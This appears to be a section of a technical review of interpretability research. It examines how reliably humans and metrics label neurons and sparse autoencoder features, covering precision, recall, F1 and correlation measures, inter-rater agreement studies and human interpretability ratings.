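Average scores can hide poor reliability. Van der Ben and colleagues labelled and scored the same sparse features of Pythia-160M separately on four collections of text. They tested whether the labels could distinguish activating texts from others, and the average score varied only from 0.655 to 0.688, where 0.5 is chance. But the intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC) was 0.15, because some features' scores rose while others fell. When the researchers kept the test texts the same and only reworded the labels, the ICC was 0.82.

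Some of the variation between collections may be real, since a feature for computer code has little to respond to in Wikipedia articles. However, the scores were also inconsistent between two collections of general web text, where this explanation is less likely.

### A label as a prediction of activation

Researchers can test a label's validity by treating it as a prediction of when the unit will be active. Oikarinen and colleagues then define "recall" as the share of activating inputs that fit the label, which Bricken and colleagues call specificity. They define "precision" as the share of inputs fitting the label that activate the unit, or sensitivity. Recall is low when the label leaves out some of what activates the unit, and precision is low when the label covers inputs that don't activate it. The two names swap if a researcher treats the unit as a detector for the concept, and the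 literature uses both conventions. Oikarinen and the same two colleagues use the detector convention in their other 2025 paper (Yan et al.).

Here are counts for an invented unit and label, tested on 10,000 inputs:

| Activation of the unit | Label fits | Label does not fit |
|---|---|---|
| Among the 20 strongest | 20 | 0 |
| Active, but weaker | 40 | 40 |
| Inactive | 140 | 9,760 |

Someone who checks the label against the top 20 examples will find that it fits all of them. Over all the inputs, however, the label fits only 60 of the 100 that activate the unit, so recall is 0.60. The label fits 200 inputs in total, so precision is 60/200 = 0.30. The check misses the 40 weaker activations that the label doesn't explain and the 140 inputs that fit the label but don't activate the unit.

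Accuracy, the share of all inputs that the label predicts correctly, is not a useful measure here because the unit is inactive on 9,900 of the 10,000 inputs. This label's accuracy is 98.2%, but a label that matched no inputs would reach 99%.

Two common measures account for both kinds of error. The F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, is 0.40 in this example. Intersection over union (IoU) divides the number of inputs that fit the label and activate the unit by the number that do at least one of these, which gives 60/240 = 0.25. The two measures always rank labels in the same order, because $\text{F1} = 2\,\text{IoU}/(1 + \text{IoU})$.

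Correlation also penalises both errors, and it can use the strength of each activation:

$$r = \frac{\sum_i (a_i - \bar{a})(c_i - \bar{c})}{\sqrt{\sum_i (a_i - \bar{a})^2 \sum_i (c_i - \bar{c})^2}}$$

Here $a_i$ is the unit's activation on input $i$, $c_i$ is 1 if the label fits that input and 0 otherwise, and the bars denote averages. If the activations in the table are reduced to "active" and "inactive", the correlation is 0.42.

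### Sanity tests for the measures

Oikarinen and colleagues investigated which measures detect labels that are too broad or too narrow. Their example is a unit that is active on pets and a dataset with pictures of two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. The labels "animal" and "pet" both have perfect recall, because they fit every picture that activates the unit, but the precision of "animal" is only 0.5, which shows that it is too broad. The label "dog" has perfect precision, because both dogs activate the unit, but its recall of 0.67 shows that it is too narrow. Of the three labels, only "pet" has a perfect IoU.

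Two tests can show whether a measure of label reliability is useful. Both start from a record of the inputs that contain the unit's correct or best-matching concept. The Missing Labels Test removes each input from the record with a probability of one half, which imitates a label that is too narrow. The Extra Labels Test adds random inputs until the record is about twice as long, which imitates a label that is too broad. A useful measure should give both altered records a lower score than the original.

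The researchers tried 18 measures on units from image and language models, and on simulated units that matched a concept perfectly. A measure passed if its score fell by more than 0.001, on a scale from 0 to 1, for over 90% of units in all the tests. Only correlation, cosine similarity, F1, IoU and the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC) passed. The results for units from real models include:

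| Measure | Units whose score fell: missing labels | Units whose score fell: extra labels |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 98.7% | 0.0% |
| Precision | 45.7% | 99.8% |
| Accuracy | 23.8% | 70.4% |
| F1 | 93.7% | 99.8% |
| Correlation | 99.4% | 99.9% |
| Correlation, half of the inputs from the top | 87.8% | 60.3% |

Recall fails because adding inputs to the record can never lower it. This affects studies in which people judge only the top examples, because those studies measure only recall. Oikarinen and colleagues say researchers use this design largely because it requires fewer judgements.

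Most of the other failures occur because many units are rarely active. Suppose a unit is active on one input in 10,000 and has a perfect label. If the label were broadened to cover twice as many inputs, it would be wrong on one input in 10,000. Its precision would fall to 0.5, but its accuracy would fall only from 1 to 0.9999. This problem especially affects sparse features, which are rarely active by design.

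The last row of the table shows that a good measure can fail on a badly chosen sample. To save effort, some researchers take half of their test inputs from those that activate the unit most strongly and choose the other half at random. Oikarinen and colleagues imitated this with 25 of each. In the invented example above, 25 random inputs have about a 70% chance of including none of the 140 that fit the label but leave the unit inactive. Weighting the inputs can correct for uneven sampling, and *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) uses this correction in a human study based on correlation.

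The tests change the record at random, but a person who writes too broad a label usually picks a real category, such as "animal" for a unit that responds to dogs. When the researchers replaced the random additions with real broader categories, the results were essentially the same. They regard the tests as a minimum requirement. Cosine similarity passed, although it has the known weakness of being very sensitive to a unit's average activation.

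They therefore also compared the measures on units whose meaning they knew, such as the output neurons of image classifiers. They used each measure to score every unit with correct and incorrect labels, then rated how well it ranked the correct pairs above the incorrect ones. A perfect ranking gets 1, and random guessing gets close to 0. Correlation did best with 0.88, followed by cosine similarity with 0.87 and AUPRC with 0.84. F1 and IoU reached 0.81, and recall 0.67. This ranking is less certain than the results of the sanity tests because units inside a network may behave differently from output neurons.

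A measure can be reliable and still be a poor guide to validity. Yan and colleagues calculate how far an estimate from a random sample may be from the true value. For a simple proportion based on $n$ inputs, the error is at most

$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2n}}$$

with a probability of at least $1 - \delta$. In the invented example, all 10,000 inputs count towards accuracy, but only the 200 that fit the label count towards precision and only the 100 active ones count towards recall. If the inputs are a random sample, the 95% margins are 0.014 for accuracy, 0.10 for precision and 0.14 for recall. Accuracy is by far the most stable of the three, yet it failed both sanity tests. The margins are wider when a researcher picks the best of many candidate labels, because a poor label may score well by luck. With 1,000 candidates, the margin for recall grows to 0.23.

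## Studies in which several people label the same units

Researchers measured how far people agree about a unit, using image models in 2018 and 2022 and language models in 2026. The labellers' tasks ranged from sorting pictures to rating a machine-written description, so a higher agreement figure in one study doesn't mean that its labellers were more reliable.

### Five people name the parts of birds

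Hamidi-Haines, Qi and colleagues (2018), in *Interactive Naming for Explaining Deep Neural Networks*, worked with a network that recognises bird species. One of its last layers has 4,096 neurons, too many for a person to go through, so for each of 12 species the researchers used a small extra network that compresses this layer into five units and still gives almost the same answers. For every picture, they kept the smallest set of units that supplied at least 90% of the evidence for the species, on average between one and three. They then highlighted the part of the picture that had activated each of these units, which produced 1,502 maps.

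Five annotators sorted the maps for each species into groups and named the groups. They did not know which unit had produced which map. They could make as many groups as they liked and leave out maps that made no sense to them, such as those that highlighted the edge of a picture. For most species, they left out roughly 20% to 40% of the maps.

The annotators mostly agreed on which maps to leave out. Of the maps that at least one member of a pair had named, both had named 79% on average. To compare the groups, the researchers matched each of one person's groups with at most one of the other's, choosing the pairing with the largest overlap. On average, 78% of the maps that both people had named fell into matching groups. When a group could match several of the other person's, so that "wing" could cover both "open wing" and "body", the figure rose to 91%.

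The annotators agreed less about names. Among the maps in one-to-one matching groups, 57% had equivalent names, such as "beak" and "nose". Including names that only overlap, such as "wing" and "wing and eye", raises the share to 98%. Multiplying the averages (0.79 × 0.78 × 0.57) suggests that, of the maps named by at least one of two annotators, only about a third were in matching groups with equivalent names.

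The researchers did not correct these figures for chance, which matters when one group is much larger than the rest. For the black-capped vireo, one annotator attributed 88% of the pictures to the eye alone. Two people who each put a random 88% of the pictures in one group and the rest in another would still agree on 0.88² + 0.12² ≈ 79% of them. Actual agreement for this species averaged 86%, which on these assumptions is a kappa of only about 0.34.

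### Three descriptions of every neuron

Hernandez and colleagues gathered a much larger collection of neuron descriptions, called MILANNOTATIONS, for *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features*. It covers seven image models, and three crowdworkers described each neuron. Each worker saw the 15 images that activated the neuron most strongly, with the relevant regions highlighted, and summarised those regions in one sentence. Workers were told that the regions might show one thing or several. They had passed a short qualification test, and they spent about 30 seconds on each neuron and earned 8 cents for it.

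The researchers measured agreement with BERTScore and give one average for each model:

| Model | Trained on ImageNet (mostly objects) | Trained on Places365 (scenes) |
|---|---|---|
| AlexNet (classifies images) | 0.25 | 0.27 |
| ResNet152 (classifies images) | 0.21 | 0.17 |
| BigGAN (generates images) | 0.26 | 0.24 |
| DINO (learns without labels) | 0.23 | – |

Hernandez and colleagues suggest that some models have clearer examples than others. They do not break the figures down by layer, so the table cannot show whether people agree more about early neurons, which often respond to colours and textures, than about later ones.

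Agreement between labelers can vary a lot from neuron to neuron within one model. Three workers described an AlexNet neuron as "the legs of animals", "legs of birds and animals" and "upper portion of animal legs". For another AlexNet neuron, the descriptions had less in common: "whiskers of animals and flowers", "items with many thin lines in a row" and "lines radiating out from a common nucleus".

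In *Interpreting Neurons in Deep Vision Networks with Language Models* (2024), another team used the collection to compare several methods that label neurons automatically, including its own. Giving every neuron the same label, "depictions", produced a higher similarity to the human descriptions than any of the methods did. The team suspects that the workers disagreed too much. If three descriptions have little in common, a vague word may be moderately close to all of them, while a specific label may be close to one and far from the other two. The team concluded that the collection was too unreliable to serve as ground truth.

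The measure may be partly at fault, because text similarity can favour short, general labels. Hernandez and colleagues' machine-written labels averaged 2.7 words and used about 1,000 different words in total, while the workers' labels averaged 4.5 words and used about 4,600. Although not necessarily more accurate, the machine labels scored between 0.31 and 0.38 against the human labels on the four image classifiers, while the human labels scored between 0.17 and 0.27 against each other.

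### Three experts sort 16,384 sparse features

In *DECODE*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) avoided the problem of wording by having people choose from fixed categories. DECODE is a tool for finding faults in machine-written labels and in the sparse features they describe. Three interpretability researchers with one to three years of experience used it on an autoencoder with 16,384 features from layer 31 of Google's language model Gemma 2 9B.

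For each feature, the tool had 20 examples, five from each quarter of the feature's activation spectrum. It also had three labels, each from a different language model, and automatic scores for how well each label distinguished the feature's activations. The experts judged whether these labels fitted and, if not, what had gone wrong, but did not write labels themselves.

They worked in three stages. In the first, they compared pairs of features with similar directions and looked for concepts that the autoencoder had divided arbitrarily. In the second, they judged whether the machine labels fitted each remaining feature. In the third, they looked for the cause of each failure. The table gives the number of features that each expert placed in a final category by hand, followed by the total after a classifier had sorted the rest:

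| Category | Meaning | Expert 1 | Expert 2 | Expert 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incoherent splitting | Two features divide one concept without a clear boundary | 26 → 57 | 16 → 18 | 14 → 42 |
| Well-explained | The labels capture what the examples share | 41 → 8,403 | 40 → 7,567 | 61 → 7,319 |
| Missed syntax | The labels omit a shared surface pattern, such as a prefix | 3 → 70 | 6 → 1,187 | 4 → 820 |
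| Missed context | The labels omit a shared topic or tone | 2 → 731 | 3 → 243 | 2 → 590 |
| Noisy activation | The examples have no coherent pattern | 16 → 7,123 | 20 → 7,369 | 25 → 7,613 |

Each expert spent about two hours labelling and made 138 to 168 judgements by hand, some provisional. These judgements gave a final category to 88, 85 and 106 features, less than 1% of the total. The classifier was trained on each expert's judgements separately and then labelled the remaining features.

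The three experts' totals are similar for the two largest categories, but they may have put different features in them. For the rare categories, even the totals differ widely. Expert 2 had 17 times as many "missed syntax" features as Expert 1, and these totals are based on six and three hand labels.

Cohen's kappa ranged from 0.481 to 0.663 for the three pairs of experts, which Kim and colleagues describe as moderate to substantial agreement. They found that the experts differed mainly in how strictly they separated well-explained features from noisy ones. If a label fits most of a feature's examples, a lenient judge may accept it, while a stricter one may conclude that the feature has no coherent meaning. Someone writing a label by hand faces the same choice when a few examples don't fit.

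These kappas are probably based on few shared labels, since only 33 features have final hand labels from more than one expert, 20 from two and 13 from all three. The published totals imply that the three pairs of experts had 16, 18 and 25 features in common. If the kappas were calculated from those hand labels, and chance agreement was about 40%, each has a 95% margin of error of roughly ±0.3. If they were calculated from the final categories of all 16,384 features, they mostly measure agreement between three classifiers.

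The features were not a random sample either, because the tool first suggested typical ones and then borderline ones that would be more useful for training the classifier. Agreement on randomly chosen features could be higher or lower.

### The experts against a reference set

To judge the quality of the experts' labels, Kim and colleagues made a reference set from the 233 features that at least one expert had placed in a final category by hand. One of the researchers and a language model, Claude Opus 4.8, first labelled each feature independently, using the same evidence the experts had seen. The researcher then read the model's reasons and chose a final label, without knowing what the experts had chosen. This took about eight hours, or two minutes per feature, which was more time than the experts had.

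The reference set is a careful second opinion, not ground truth, as Kim and colleagues acknowledge. It reflects one person's understanding of the categories, and the model's reasons may have influenced that person. No one tested the labels by feeding new text to the network. An expert who disagrees with the reference set may be wrong about the feature, or may draw the line between "well-explained" and "noisy" in a different place.

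The researchers compared labels with the reference set using macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for the five categories. They chose it so that the two largest categories would not dominate the result. However, the reference set has only 16 "missed syntax" features and 11 "missed context" features, so a few judgements about these can change the score noticeably.

| Source of the labels | Macro-F1 |
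|---|---|
| Fixed cut-offs on automatic scores | 0.36 |
| One expert, including the classifier's labels | 0.37 to 0.41 |
| Two experts combined | 0.50 to 0.54 |
| Three experts combined | 0.62 |
| One expert, hand labels only | 0.60 to 0.65 |
| One expert, classifier's labels only | 0.23 to 0.29 |

The three experts' combined score was 0.62, and each expert scored between 0.60 and 0.65 on the features they had labelled by hand. Their individual scores on the full reference set were much lower, but those scores rely on the classifier for more than half of the features, while the combined score uses a hand label for every one.

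Kim and colleagues measured the two effects separately. Replacing the classifier's labels with another expert's hand labels led to a net gain of 158 correct labels, summed over the three sessions. Majority voting added only nine, but it could not have added many more, because only 33 features had more than one hand label and an unresolved tie counted as an error. The experiment therefore doesn't show how many more labels would be correct if three experts all inspected the same features.

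The hand labels caught noisy features that the automatic scores missed. Cut-offs on those scores identified only 10% of the features labelled noisy in the reference set, and classed most of the others as "well-explained". The individual experts' sessions identified between 67% and 87% of them. The experts' classifiers may also do better on the remaining 16,151 features than their low scores suggest, because the reference set contains many borderline cases.

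### Reading the machine's suggestion first

Anchoring happens when an early suggestion pulls later judgements towards it. DECODE makes anchoring possible because it groups similar phrases from the three machine labels and displays what they have in common. Experts 1 and 3 read the examples and formed their own idea before looking at these phrases, while Expert 2 looked at the phrases first.

For feature 10361, the shared phrase was "missing". Expert 2 searched the examples for that idea, found few matches and marked the labels as needing revision. In the third stage, they noticed that the examples expressed the idea in other ways, such as "citation omitted", and changed the verdict to "well-explained". Expert 2 reversed two more verdicts in the same way. The other two experts showed no such effect. Kim and colleagues recommend that people study the examples before they see any suggested label.

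This is a sensible precaution, although the evidence comes from one person and three features. The third stage required a closer look at every rejected label, so Expert 2 might have changed some verdicts anyway. Reading the examples first did not stop experts from using the machine labels. When Expert 1 could find no pattern in feature 582, they borrowed the phrase "careful examination of records" from those labels, checked it against the examples and rejected it.

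The procedure could reveal only one kind of anchoring, because a feature that an expert judged "well-explained" in the second stage did not go on to the third. An expert who had accepted a wrong suggestion was therefore not asked to reconsider it. Accepting a wrong suggestion may be the more serious mistake for studies of agreement, because two people who first read the same plausible but wrong label may both accept it. Hand labels can carry the same risk when annotators start from machine-written labels, as Ameisen and colleagues sometimes did when they annotated their graphs.

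### A fault that appears only in pairs

While comparing pairs of features, Expert 1 found that feature 13143 responded to words beginning with "sta", such as "station", "static" and "Stanford", while feature 13256 responded only to "state". Together, they seemed to cover all the words with this prefix, but "state" had its own feature for no apparent reason. The expert classified the pair as incoherent splitting.

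A person who labelled only one of the two features would have had little reason to suspect that the first doesn't fire on "state". "Words beginning with 'sta'" fits every example of the first feature, and "references to 'state'" accurately describes the second, so several labellers could agree completely on both descriptions without noticing the exception. As in the cases of feature absorption that Chanin and colleagues studied, the first feature's examples don't reveal the exception.

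The experts' totals ranged from 18 to 57 features out of 16,384, which suggests that such cases are rare. The true number may be higher, because the tool by default left out pairs whose directions had a cosine similarity below 0.40, and in individual sessions the experts identified only 23% to 44% of the features assigned to this category in the reference set.

Comparing features also helps when their labels are the same. About 82% of the hand-labelled features that McCann analysed share their label with at least one other feature. The annotator's notes show that some features labelled "plural nouns" respond in different settings, such as algebra or scientific writing. If a second labeller also wrote "plural nouns" for each of them, the two labellers would agree perfectly even though their labels leave out these differences.

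### Two raters judge 40 features

In *From Input to Output*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) had two researchers rate labels that an AI agent wrote for sparse features in Gemma 2 2B. The agent separately describes what activates a feature and what the feature does, then explains how the two are connected. In an illustrative example, a feature responds to words about cats and makes words such as "cute" and "lovely" more likely.

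The two raters worked independently on 40 features, without seeing the automatic scores. They rated how plausible each explanation of the connection was, from 1 to 5. They also classified the relation between the two sides as "equivalent" (the same concept), "shift" (different concepts with a clear link) or "break" (no established link).

For the plausibility ratings, Liu and colleagues use a weighted form of kappa, which treats a large disagreement as worse than a small one:

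$$\kappa_w = 1 - \frac{\sum_{i,j}(i-j)^2\, o_{ij}}{\sum_{i,j}(i-j)^2\, e_{ij}}$$

Here $o_{ij}$ is the share of features that received rating $i$ from the first person and $j$ from the second, and $e_{ij}$ is the share expected by chance. A one-point disagreement counts one-sixteenth as much as a four-point disagreement. The weighted kappa was 0.841, and the two ratings differed by at most one point for 37 of the 40 features.

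The raters agreed less often on the type of relation. They chose the same type for 28 features, or 70%, which gives an ordinary kappa of 0.576. The two kappas are not directly comparable, because only the first gives credit for near misses. The sample also included explanations with low, middling and high automatic scores. This range tends to raise agreement on plausibility, because it is easier to tell good explanations from bad ones than to rank several good ones.

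The figures for the type of relation also contain a clue about the disagreement. Solving the formula for kappa gives the agreement expected by chance:

$$p_e = \frac{p_o - \kappa}{1 - \kappa} = \frac{0.70 - 0.576}{1 - 0.576} \approx 0.29$$

The two raters must have used the three types in different proportions, because otherwise this number could not be below one third. At least part of their disagreement was therefore about where one type ends and the next begins. The experts who used DECODE had similar difficulty telling "well-explained" from "noisy".

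Liu and colleagues used a language model to classify 215 features with well-supported descriptions of both sides, and checked the results themselves. They classified 70.7% as "shift" or "break", which is one of the study's main findings. Two experienced raters disagreed about the type for three features in ten, so the exact percentage depends partly on who classifies the features.

Both raters judged a finished text and the evidence for it. They might have agreed less if each had written a label from scratch, as the MILANNOTATIONS workers did. The raters also scored how well the description of the inputs fitted each feature, which is closer to ordinary labelling, but the published agreement figures do not include those scores.

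### Whether people agree less about mixed units

None of the four studies directly compares agreement on monosemantic and polysemantic units. The best evidence comes from the bird study, because Hamidi-Haines and colleagues also measured how mixed their units were. For each unit, they found the group that contained most of its maps. They then calculated purity, the share of all named maps that belonged to their unit's main group. Purity would be 1 if every unit had a single meaning.

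The common tern had the lowest average purity (0.37) and the lowest agreement between annotators (0.69, tied with the mallard). The red-winged blackbird had the highest average purity (0.77) and the highest agreement (0.96). Across all 12 species, the correlation between purity and agreement, calculated from the published averages, is 0.91.

That fits the idea that mixed units are harder to label consistently, but the number of groups could also explain it. If people see only a few groups in the pictures of a species, purity and agreement will both tend to be high, whatever the units are like. Purity also depends on the annotator, because someone who divides the pictures more finely will find more meanings in the same unit. For the green jay, purity was 0.44 according to one person's groups and 0.75 according to two others'.

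In MILANNOTATIONS, workers sometimes labeled a neuron differently when it responded to a mixture of concepts. Three workers described one such neuron as "plaid shirts and trees", "stripes and plaid shirts" and "plaid shirts, trees, bushes". All three mentioned the shirts, but one left out the trees. Hernandez and colleagues do not report whether such omissions lowered agreement for mixed neurons in general. Workers also saw only the top 15 images for each neuron, so a mixed neuron with one dominant concept could look monosemantic and receive three matching labels.

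The experts who used DECODE were more likely to see a second meaning because their examples came from the whole activation spectrum, but they had no category for polysemantic features. A feature with two clear meanings could count as "well-explained" if the machine labels mentioned both, or as "noisy" if an expert expected one coherent pattern. The experts disagreed most about the boundary between these two categories, so polysemantic features may have caused some of their disagreement. Kim and colleagues did not count these features separately, and Liu and colleagues do not separate them from the clean ones among their 40 features.

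In all four studies, the people who judged a unit worked from the same examples, so their agreement does not show whether labellers with different datasets would see different concepts. Such disagreement is more likely for mixed units than for units with one meaning, as the earlier example of the unit $A + B$ showed.

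## Comparisons of neurons with sparse features by human raters

In two studies of language models, from 2023 and 2024, people rated sparse features as much more interpretable than neurons. This is close to a direct comparison of monosemantic units with polysemantic ones, although no one established beforehand how many meanings each unit had.

### One annotator and 412 activation intervals

In the 2023 study by Bricken and colleagues, one person scored units from their small language model without knowing which were neurons and which were sparse features. The annotator, Adam Jermyn, was a co-author of the paper and had helped write the scoring rubric.

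The researchers wanted to avoid judging units by their strongest examples alone. They divided each unit's activation spectrum into 11 evenly spaced intervals between zero and the maximum, and drew examples from across them. Jermyn formed one interpretation of the unit from all the intervals and from the tokens it promotes, then scored individual intervals against that interpretation. He scored 412 intervals from 162 units, or about two and a half per unit. The rubric has five scored questions:

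| Question | Points |
|---|---|
| How confident is the annotator in the interpretation? | 0–3 |
| How well do the active tokens fit it? | 0–5 |
| How well do the tokens that the unit promotes fit it? | 0–3 |
| If some promoted tokens don't fit, does the size of the effect separate them from those that do? | 0–1 |
| How specific is the interpretation? | 0–3 |

The maximum is 14, not 15, because the one-point question applies only when the promoted tokens have already lost a point.

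The median neuron scored 0, which means Jermyn could not form any hypothesis about it. The median interval of a sparse feature scored 12. Bricken and colleagues consider scores above 8 "quite interpretable", though they call this threshold very subjective.

A score of 12 does not guarantee that weak activations fit the label. Only the question about active tokens depends on the interval. The questions about confidence, specificity and promoted tokens concern the whole unit and are worth up to 9 points, so an interval in which no token fitted the interpretation could still pass the threshold of 8. Intervals with weaker activations fitted the interpretations less well than those with stronger ones.

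The low score for neurons is ambiguous because the rubric requires a single interpretation. A neuron with four clear but unrelated meanings might score as badly as one with no visible pattern. The examples also came from the whole activation spectrum, where a second meaning is easier to see.

Bricken and colleagues left out 460 of the 4,096 sparse features, about 11%, because they were never or almost never active. They say that hardly any of the almost inactive ones were interpretable. If all 460 had been scored zero, the median would have dropped to roughly the 44th percentile of the remaining features, so leaving them out probably made little difference to the result.

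Relying on one annotator is a more serious limitation, because agreement between raters can't be measured. The blinding may also have been imperfect. Sparse features are active on few tokens and neurons usually on many, so an annotator who knew the project well might have guessed which was which.

### Ratings from 0 to 100

Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, collected ratings from more people. They call these raters crowdworkers but recruited them from the Slack channel of ARENA, whose members are machine-learning researchers interested in AI safety. The raters judged units from Pythia-70M, a six-layer language model.

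For each unit, the annotators saw the tokens with the strongest activations, the tokens whose probabilities changed most when the researchers switched the unit off, and a series of passages with the active tokens shaded. They wrote a description of the unit and rated its interpretability from 0 to 100. The average ratings were:

| How the researchers chose the units | Neurons | Sparse features |
|---|---|---|
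| At random | 32.6 | 52.8 |
| 30 largest estimated effects on subject–verb agreement | 30.2 | 62.3 |
| 30 largest estimated effects on a profession classifier | 36.0 | 81.5 |

The gap between sparse features and neurons is 20 points for random units, 32 for the agreement task and 46 for the classifier. The highest figure for sparse features (81.5) and the lowest for neurons (30.2) come from different tasks, so comparing them would exaggerate the gap.

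To choose units for the agreement task, Marks and colleagues used pairs of inputs such as "The teacher" and "The teachers". They measured the model's preference for one verb form over the other as a difference in log probabilities, for example $m = \log P(\text{are}) - \log P(\text{is})$. The effect of a unit is the change in $m$ on the first input, $x_1$, when the unit's activation takes the value $a_2$ that it has on the second:

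$$\text{effect} = m(x_1 \mid a = a_2) - m(x_1)$$

Measuring this separately for every unit would take too long, so they estimated it from the model's gradients. They had no paired inputs for the classifier, which tells professors from nurses by their biographies, so there they estimated the effect of setting each unit to zero.

Marks and colleagues did not test why the selected sparse features scored higher. One possible reason is that a random sample can include features that contribute little to any prediction and have no obvious meaning, while features that matter for the classifier tend to represent familiar things, such as gendered pronouns, women's names or words about nursing. Features that matter for agreement represent grammar, which the annotators often overlooked, describing a feature by topic, as in "text about politics", when the pattern was grammatical, as in "plural nouns".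 This may be why the agreement features scored 19 points lower than the classifier features.

Selection made little difference to the neurons' ratings, which fell by 2 points for one task and rose by 3 for the other. A neuron can have a large effect on a task and still respond to many other things. For example, one neuron with a large effect on the classifier was active at the beginnings and ends of sentences, but more strongly on any token in a sentence that contained capital letters or numbers. The researchers could not tell whether it had more to do with gender or profession.

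The average of 81.5 is therefore relevant to labeling the most influential units in one task, as people do in attribution graphs, but 52.8 is the better guide for labeling a whole autoencoder. Both averages were published without a measure of spread, so 52.8 could mean that most features were half clear, or that about half were clear and the others were not.

The neurons in this study are also a broader group than usual. Marks and colleagues use "neuron" for any single entry in the lists of numbers that the model passes between its parts, including the outputs of attention layers. There is less reason to expect such an entry to match a concept, because no ReLU or similar function acts on each entry separately. Many entries can also be negative, so the annotator has two patterns to explain. Part of the 20-point gap between random units may come from this choice of neurons.

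### Blinded ratings of newer autoencoders

Later rater studies compared types of sparse autoencoder with each other, not with neurons. *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (Rajamanoharan et al., 2024) tested an autoencoder that computes whether a feature is active separately from how active it is. Five people rated 150 features from the language model Pythia-2.8B, and seven rated 192 from Gemma-7B. They saw the features in random order and did not know which autoencoder each came from. They looked for an explanation of each feature, particularly of the examples that activated it most strongly, and answered "yes", "maybe" or "no" to whether it was interpretable.

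The researchers scored these answers as 2, 1 and 0. They matched ratings of the two types by model, layer, position in the layer and rater, so that a lenient rater would not favour either type. Gated features scored 0.13 points higher on average, with a 90% confidence interval from 0 to 0.26. The test for an improvement gave a p-value of 0.060, and the researchers concluded only that Gated features are at least comparable to the older kind.

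For *Jumping Ahead* (2024), Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues showed five people examples from the whole activation spectrum of features of Gemma 2 9B and asked whether the features were "mostly monosemantic". The raters gave 405 ratings, five for each of 81 autoencoders, and rated the three types of autoencoder similarly. With 135 ratings per type, the margin of error for the difference between two types' shares of "yes" answers is up to about 12 percentage points, so the study could have missed a modest difference.

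These studies used more raters than Bricken and colleagues did and made more closely matched comparisons. They suggest that the choice between these types affects human ratings much less than the choice between neurons and sparse features did in the earlier work. However, they provide little evidence about reliability. In the Gated study, only one person rated each feature, so agreement between raters can't be measured.

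### Image similarity as a substitute for human raters

Two studies of image models built an automatic score, checked it against human judgements, and then used it instead of human raters to compare neurons with other directions. The result therefore depends on whether the score works equally well for both kinds of unit.

*Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems* (Klindt, Sanborn and colleagues, 2023) used a measure of image similarity to predict people's choices in an experiment by Zimmermann and colleagues. In that experiment, people saw nine images that activated a neuron strongly and nine that activated it weakly, then chose which of two new images would activate it strongly. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the measure predicted their choices with a score of up to 0.71 in the early layers of one network, but it did worse in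 later layers.

They then used image similarity to score units in an early layer of a network with the same design but different training images. A unit scored well if its top five images resembled one another. Directions found by clustering the network's activations scored slightly higher than directions from a sparse autoencoder, and both scored higher than the 256 neurons.

This is weak evidence about human labelling because people had judged only neurons, and those neurons were in other networks. Klindt and colleagues also found a gap between clusters and neurons before training, when similarity in colour was the main pattern. Two people might both label such a unit "mostly green images", but the label would not reflect anything the network had learned.

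Pach and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models*, proposed a monosemanticity score for models such as CLIP, which relates images to text. It is the average similarity between pairs of images, with more weight on pairs that both activate the unit strongly:

$$\text{MS} = \frac{\sum_{n \neq m} a_n a_m s_{nm}}{\sum_{n \neq m} a_n a_m}$$

Here $a_n$ is the unit's activation on image $n$, rescaled to between 0 and 1, and $s_{nm}$ is the similarity of images $n$ and $m$ according to a separate image model. The paper's formula divides by the number of pairs instead of the total weight. Under that formula, a feature active on 1% of images could score at most 0.0001, so the reported scores of up to 1.00 fit the version above.

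To check the score, Pach and colleagues showed people the top 16 images for each of two units and asked, "Which set of images looks more similar and focused on the same thing?" The study covered 1,000 pairs of units. Three online workers from a pool of 71 judged each pair, for 2 cents an answer, and the majority answer was used.

The majority chose the unit with the higher score in 79.0% of cases. This figure was 55.7%, barely better than chance, when the two scores differed by less than 0.1, and 93.5% when they differed by 0.8 to 0.9, although a table in the appendix lists 100% for this last group. The researchers had deliberately included many pairs with large differences. Sparse features from the last layer of CLIP had average scores of about 0.2 with a standard deviation almost as large, so two random features would typically differ by around 0.2. With a difference of that size, workers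 agreed with the score about two-thirds of the time.

The units came from a mixed pool of neurons and sparse features, and Pach and colleagues do not report how often people preferred a sparse feature to a neuron. Sparse features did score much higher. Neurons in CLIP's last layer averaged 0.0135 with almost no variation, while the average for sparse features ranged from 0.12 to 0.23, depending on the autoencoder.

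Much of this gap could come from how often the units are active. Suppose that 16 of 1,000 images show parrots, that any two parrot images have a similarity of 0.9, and that all other pairs have a similarity of 0.01. A unit with a rescaled activation of 1 on the parrot images and 0 on the others scores 0.9. If its activation on the others is 0.5 instead, the parrot pairs make up about 0.1% of the total weight and the score drops to 0.011. Someone looking at the top 16 images would see the same parrots in both cases.

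Like the second unit, CLIP's neurons have a nonzero activation on every image. Their scores are nearly identical, as we would expect if the formula mostly averages over unrelated images. These neurons may not be monosemantic, as the scores suggest, but the scores can't show whether their top images are easy to name. The workers judged only top images, so their answers don't show whether the neurons are monosemantic.

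Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026) found further reason to doubt that the monosemanticity score predicts how well a unit can be labelled. In *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, they evaluated sparse autoencoders for several image models. The score did not correlate with the other common measures of interpretability, or with how well machine-written labels predicted activations, a measure they had checked in a user study.

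### Clear units and correct labels

A rater can find a unit clear and still misunderstand it. If an annotator in the study by Marks and colleagues had confidently described a plural-noun feature as "text about politics", they would have given it a high rating and a wrong label. The ratings measure how interpretable each unit seemed, and the researchers did not report how many of the written descriptions were correct.

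The rubric of Bricken and colleagues comes closer to testing the interpretation, because the rater compares it with weak activations and with the tokens the unit promotes. But the same person wrote the interpretation and judged its fit, using the same evidence. A sparse feature with exceptions caused by absorption could also receive the maximum score.

Ratings depend on the examples shown to raters as well as on the unit. In a blinded pilot study for *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026), four people and two AI models rated 100 randomly chosen sparse features by looking at generated images. They gave the same features higher scores, and their descriptions varied less, when the images came from one generation method than when they came from two others. A low rating can therefore result from poor examples even when the unit has a clear meaning.

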